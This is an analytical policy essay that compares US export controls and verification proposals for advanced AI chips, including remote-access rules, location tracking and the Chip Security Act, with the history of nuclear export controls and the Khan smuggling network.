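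Chinese companies found a different substitute in renting computing capacity. After the controls began, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips probably went on to China, while others stayed in data centres that served Chinese customers. WilmerHale's law-firm briefing, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reports that under earlier BIS guidance, providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export rules because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described remote access as "a path of least resistance" around the controls on shipments.

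The US government restricted this route on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, which the Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them.

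The legal basis is open to challenge. BIS claims the practice has been illegal since 2023, but WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it this authority, which suggests it doubted it already had the power. Still, the gap lasted about four years, whereas the nuclear suppliers took fourteen years to get from their 1978 guidelines to a shared list of dual-use goods.

### Countries in between

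Most of the goods that inspectors found in Libya had passed through Dubai, which had no centrifuge programme of its own. Advanced chips can be diverted through third countries in much the same way. Because of this risk, the November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts companies headquartered in the United States. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One was Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company alleged to have helped provide restricted chips to China.

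American officials have a longer legal reach than the nuclear suppliers had. Their rules still apply to a chip after export and cover later changes in its use, even by a company that took no part in the original sale. A European ministry in the 1990s mostly had to trust officials in Turkey or Dubai once the goods had arrived. But an American agent still needs local help to search a warehouse in Malaysia, and a government that has attracted billions of dollars of investment in data centres may be reluctant to give that help.

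Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Each figure helps check the other, because a site that reports many working chips but uses little electricity has either switched them off or lost them.

Smugglers can also move to a sixth country. Khan's associates could choose from several places with weak enforcement, and BIS seems to expect something similar. It plans to watch for other governments that tolerate evasion and has mentioned import restrictions as a possible response.

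### Informants

Intelligence officers learned about Libya's order from people inside Khan's network, while the shipping papers for the goods looked ordinary. IAEA inspectors also rely largely on tips from national intelligence agencies when they look for secret sites, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023).

The Houston chip case supports this, since agents relied on a logistics firm that could describe what was in the boxes. The US Senate has passed a bill to encourage more such reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines resulting from their information and require BIS to investigate any credible report within 60 days. The House has not yet passed it.

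The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers the same percentages and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). But that regulator mostly fines companies that can pay. A share of the fine might tempt an employee of a large server maker, but it offers much less to someone who knows about a shell company like Hao Global, which had almost no assets.

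Officials must also act on what they learn, which American and British agencies were slow to do with Khan. Citing a New York Times investigation, Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A year passed before Megaspeed went on the Entity List. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure.

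### Penalties

It is harder to show that light penalties kept the nuclear suppliers willing to sell. Courts sentenced the Tinners, Lerch and Wisser years after the network had collapsed, so those sentences cannot have encouraged them to join it. Van Doorne's earlier conduct is better evidence. The company kept shipping steel tubes after a Dutch ministry had told it to stop, presumably because it did not expect serious consequences.

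In June 2026 a California court imposed a prison sentence of a year and a day, which may not deter someone who expects to make millions in the chip trade. Established companies have more to fear because the government can cut them off from American chips, whereas Khan's workshops did not depend on any one supplier. A front company set up for a single deal has no future business to protect, so prison is the main deterrent for its owners.

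### Where chips differ from centrifuges

Far fewer companies make the essential goods for AI than for nuclear programs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. That makes supervision at the factory easier, but the product also leaves the factory ready to use. A buyer who receives one smuggled server has a working machine, whereas Libya's crates of centrifuge parts were useless without rotors.

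Using the server also takes less tacit knowledge, because nobody has to balance a rotor by hand and engineers learn to run such machines in ordinary commercial jobs. Some of the skill is still scarce. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, and training one model across thousands of chips is not routine. But China has many such people, whereas Libya had hardly anyone who could run a centrifuge.

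Chips lose their value much faster than centrifuges. In 2003 Iran was building a plant for more than 50,000 P-1 centrifuges, a type based on designs from the early 1970s, and they would still have enriched uranium. Since the H200, Nvidia has released its Blackwell chips and is already selling their successor, Vera Rubin. A two-year delay therefore harms a chip buyer far more than it harmed Iran. Because chips change so quickly, officials also have to keep revising the control list. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Lau and colleagues describe the ban in the bill's revised text as permanent.

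Investigators looking for smuggled AI chips have to find them in a market where most orders are legitimate. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to the internet company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said it halted its H200 shipments to China. Khan's largest known order was for 10,000 centrifuges, and no government was licensing similar sales at the time.

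Remote use of AI chips has no nuclear counterpart, since a government cannot enrich uranium by logging in to someone else's plant. Remote use is harder to detect at a border than smuggling, but the operator keeps control of the machine. An operator who discovers a forbidden customer can cut off access the same day, which is not possible once a server has been smuggled out.

### A centrifuge plant and 100,000 chips

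According to a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp described a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. A few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

The number of centrifuges needed to produce a weapon depends heavily on how good they are. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives roughly 2,500 centrifuges for 20 weapons a year, or 125 per weapon. The estimate for North Korea's new plant at Yongbyon works out to more than 1,100 per weapon.

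Published figures for servers allow a rough comparison. Nvidia rates its DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips, at up to 10.2 kilowatts, and its standard layout puts four servers in a rack. The price below is $281,000 per server, from the Earthmade indictment. The middle row assumes that the H800 chips DeepSeek used to train its V3 model draw as much power as H100s.

| | Servers | Space | Electricity | Price |
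|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp's plant, one bomb a year | None | A school cafeteria | One diesel generator | $20 million (2014) |
| 750 chips, the remote-access threshold | 94 | 24 racks | 1 megawatt | $26 million |
| 2,048 chips, as used for DeepSeek's V3 | 256 | 64 racks | 2.6 megawatts | $72 million |
| 100,000 chips | 12,500 | 3,125 racks | 128 megawatts | $3.5 billion |

The largest cluster would cost about 175 times as much as the centrifuge plant. Its servers alone would need about 128 megawatts, or 64 big diesel generators, assuming each supplies two megawatts. Cooling and other equipment might add a quarter, for a total of about 160 megawatts, roughly what 130,000 American homes use on average.

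The difference in floor space is smaller. At three square metres a rack, including the aisles, the racks would cover some 9,400 square metres, about four times the area of the school gymnasium in the MIT lecture. A large warehouse could hold them, but the power lines, substation, cooling plant and heat would be much harder to hide.

A large cluster of AI chips should be harder to hide than a centrifuge plant. In this respect it is more like the wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which covered 44 acres and used about three times as much electricity as Detroit. Kemp calls detecting a secret centrifuge programme "enormously difficult", but analysts with satellite images and electricity records should have little trouble finding 100,000 chips in one place.

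Analysts who spotted a data centre in satellite images would not necessarily know who made its chips. China has many lawful data centres, and a satellite cannot distinguish a smuggled Nvidia server from a Huawei one through the roof. Someone would need to get inside or find an informant to identify the chips.

The advantage also shrinks quickly as clusters get smaller. The remote-access rule begins at 750 chips. Servers for that many would need only about half the output of one two-megawatt generator and would cost $26 million, not much more than Kemp's plant. A company that spread 100,000 chips over a hundred ordinary buildings would present a hundred small targets, though it would have trouble training one large model on them.

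Scher considers clusters of fewer than eight H100s, less than one full server, effectively undetectable. He cites a finding that researchers developed around half of the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than that. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes many more chips, so the later stages of such research are easier to detect.

A trained model is even harder to control because it is a file that can be copied. The closest parallel in the Khan network is the centrifuge designs that his associates copied onto compact discs. But a buyer still had to build a working plant from those designs, which Libya never managed to do. Someone who copies a trained model needs only enough chips to run it. In *Part III*, a study of security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that a thief might have to compromise only one device to steal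 a model.

### Registries, location checks and inspections

Several proposals for chips borrow directly from nuclear practice. In 2023 Baker asked whether inspectors could check declared stocks of chips as they check nuclear material, and roughly estimated that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear safeguards. In September 2024 Belfield proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement". It would give every advanced chip its own number in a registry, record each change of owner, and require random audits. Only countries that accepted oversight by a new international agency could import the chips, much as the trigger list made safeguards a condition of supply.

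In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie proposed registering chip factories and data centres as well. They also want inspectors to take apart a random sample of new chips, perhaps one in a thousand, to look for tampering. If someone has tampered with *n* chips and each has a probability *p* of selection, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one in a thousand, that chance is 63 percent for a thousand altered chips but under 10 percent for a hundred, so random sampling, too, works better against large schemes than small ones.

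Location checks are closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have some way of showing whether they have been diverted. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, in a version that did not require built-in location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Commerce Department could choose among inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip. A signal can help show where a chip is because no reply travels faster than light, so the delay in the chip's reply sets a maximum distance.

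The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment on his account.

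On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and can verify their identity and location. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but it has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

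Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China. A more serious limitation is that a missing response shows that something is wrong but not where the chip has gone. Even so, such a check could have exposed the dummy servers in the $2.5 billion case much earlier, because a replica has no chip to respond.

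On 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to add the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and a measure on chipmaking tools to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill.

The act's inspections are weaker than nuclear ones. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be at short notice, so a company could tidy up before the auditors arrived. The dummy servers support her argument, since both the manufacturer and a government officer had inspected the stock.

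A right to inspect at short notice may not be enough either. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand such an inspection at any site in another member country, but Scher notes that none has ever done so.

### Objections to the nuclear model

Most governments chose to join the NPT, which offers them civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections. The chip controls are American rules aimed at China, a rival that never agreed to them. Inspectors could enter Natanz because Iran was a party to the treaty. Nobody has a comparable right to enter a data centre in China, and software that reports a chip's location cannot give anyone that right.

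Beijing already distrusts Nvidia's chips, and China's cybersecurity agency has questioned the company about possible backdoors, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia denies that there are any, and argued in August 2025 that a remote "kill switch" would give hackers a way in, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports. That objection is reasonable, but the bill does not require kill switches, and software experts told Reuters that a chip can report its location without becoming less secure.

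Inspectors would also have difficulty deciding what to look for. Uranium enriched to 90 percent has few innocent uses, and a swab can detect it, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a medical model or a cyber weapon. Belfield accepts that computing power is only a proxy for danger. He also concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for huge clusters. Scher argues that a treaty to halt dangerous AI would have to restrict research as well as chips, because progress could otherwise continue through better algorithms and data.

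Baker is fairly optimistic about verification, but he says engineers would first have to develop ways of checking chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later. He points out that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, as the IAEA's did after the discovery of Iraq's programme. That history offers some encouragement about what inspectors can eventually do, but less about how soon, since the nuclear system took decades to build and chips can become outdated in a few years.

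### Would strict controls help China's chipmakers?

Kemp found that nuclear controls encourage governments to develop centrifuges at home. Critics of the chip controls similarly warn that a Chinese company unable to buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei and so pay for research that improves Huawei's next chip.

The warning is plausible, because a protected home market is valuable to any manufacturer. But China's government had made self-sufficiency in chips a public goal by 2015, in its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the first American controls. The controls may have sped up that effort, but they did not start it. Reopening sales does not necessarily reverse the effect either. Of the 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved by May 2026, none had shipped, although US conditions on the sales may partly explain this.

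Advanced chips are also much harder to make than a basic centrifuge. Kemp's argument depends on a 1960s centrifuge design that is good enough for a bomb program and that ordinary workshops can now produce. An old chip design is a handicap for an AI developer whose competitors have the newest chips, though a government with enough money and electricity can partly compensate by using more chips. The machines that make advanced chips come from a handful of companies, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, whose engineers maintain them using the kind of tacit knowledge that Libya lacked.

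The Match Act, a measure in the defence bill, would restrict sales of more chipmaking tools to China. It resembles the nuclear suppliers' decision in 1992 to control the tools and materials used to make items on the trigger list. Eastland reports that lawmakers softened a proposed ban on servicing restricted machines already in China, so that companies would instead need American permission. The bill provides for the United States to negotiate with allied governments before it applies its rules abroad.

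ASML still expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has a strong commercial reason to resist, as West Germany did over Pakistan. If China can keep buying and servicing the tools, a ban on Nvidia's chips will probably do more to help Chinese chipmakers than to hold China back. If it cannot, a lack of equipment may limit how much those chipmakers gain from the protected market.
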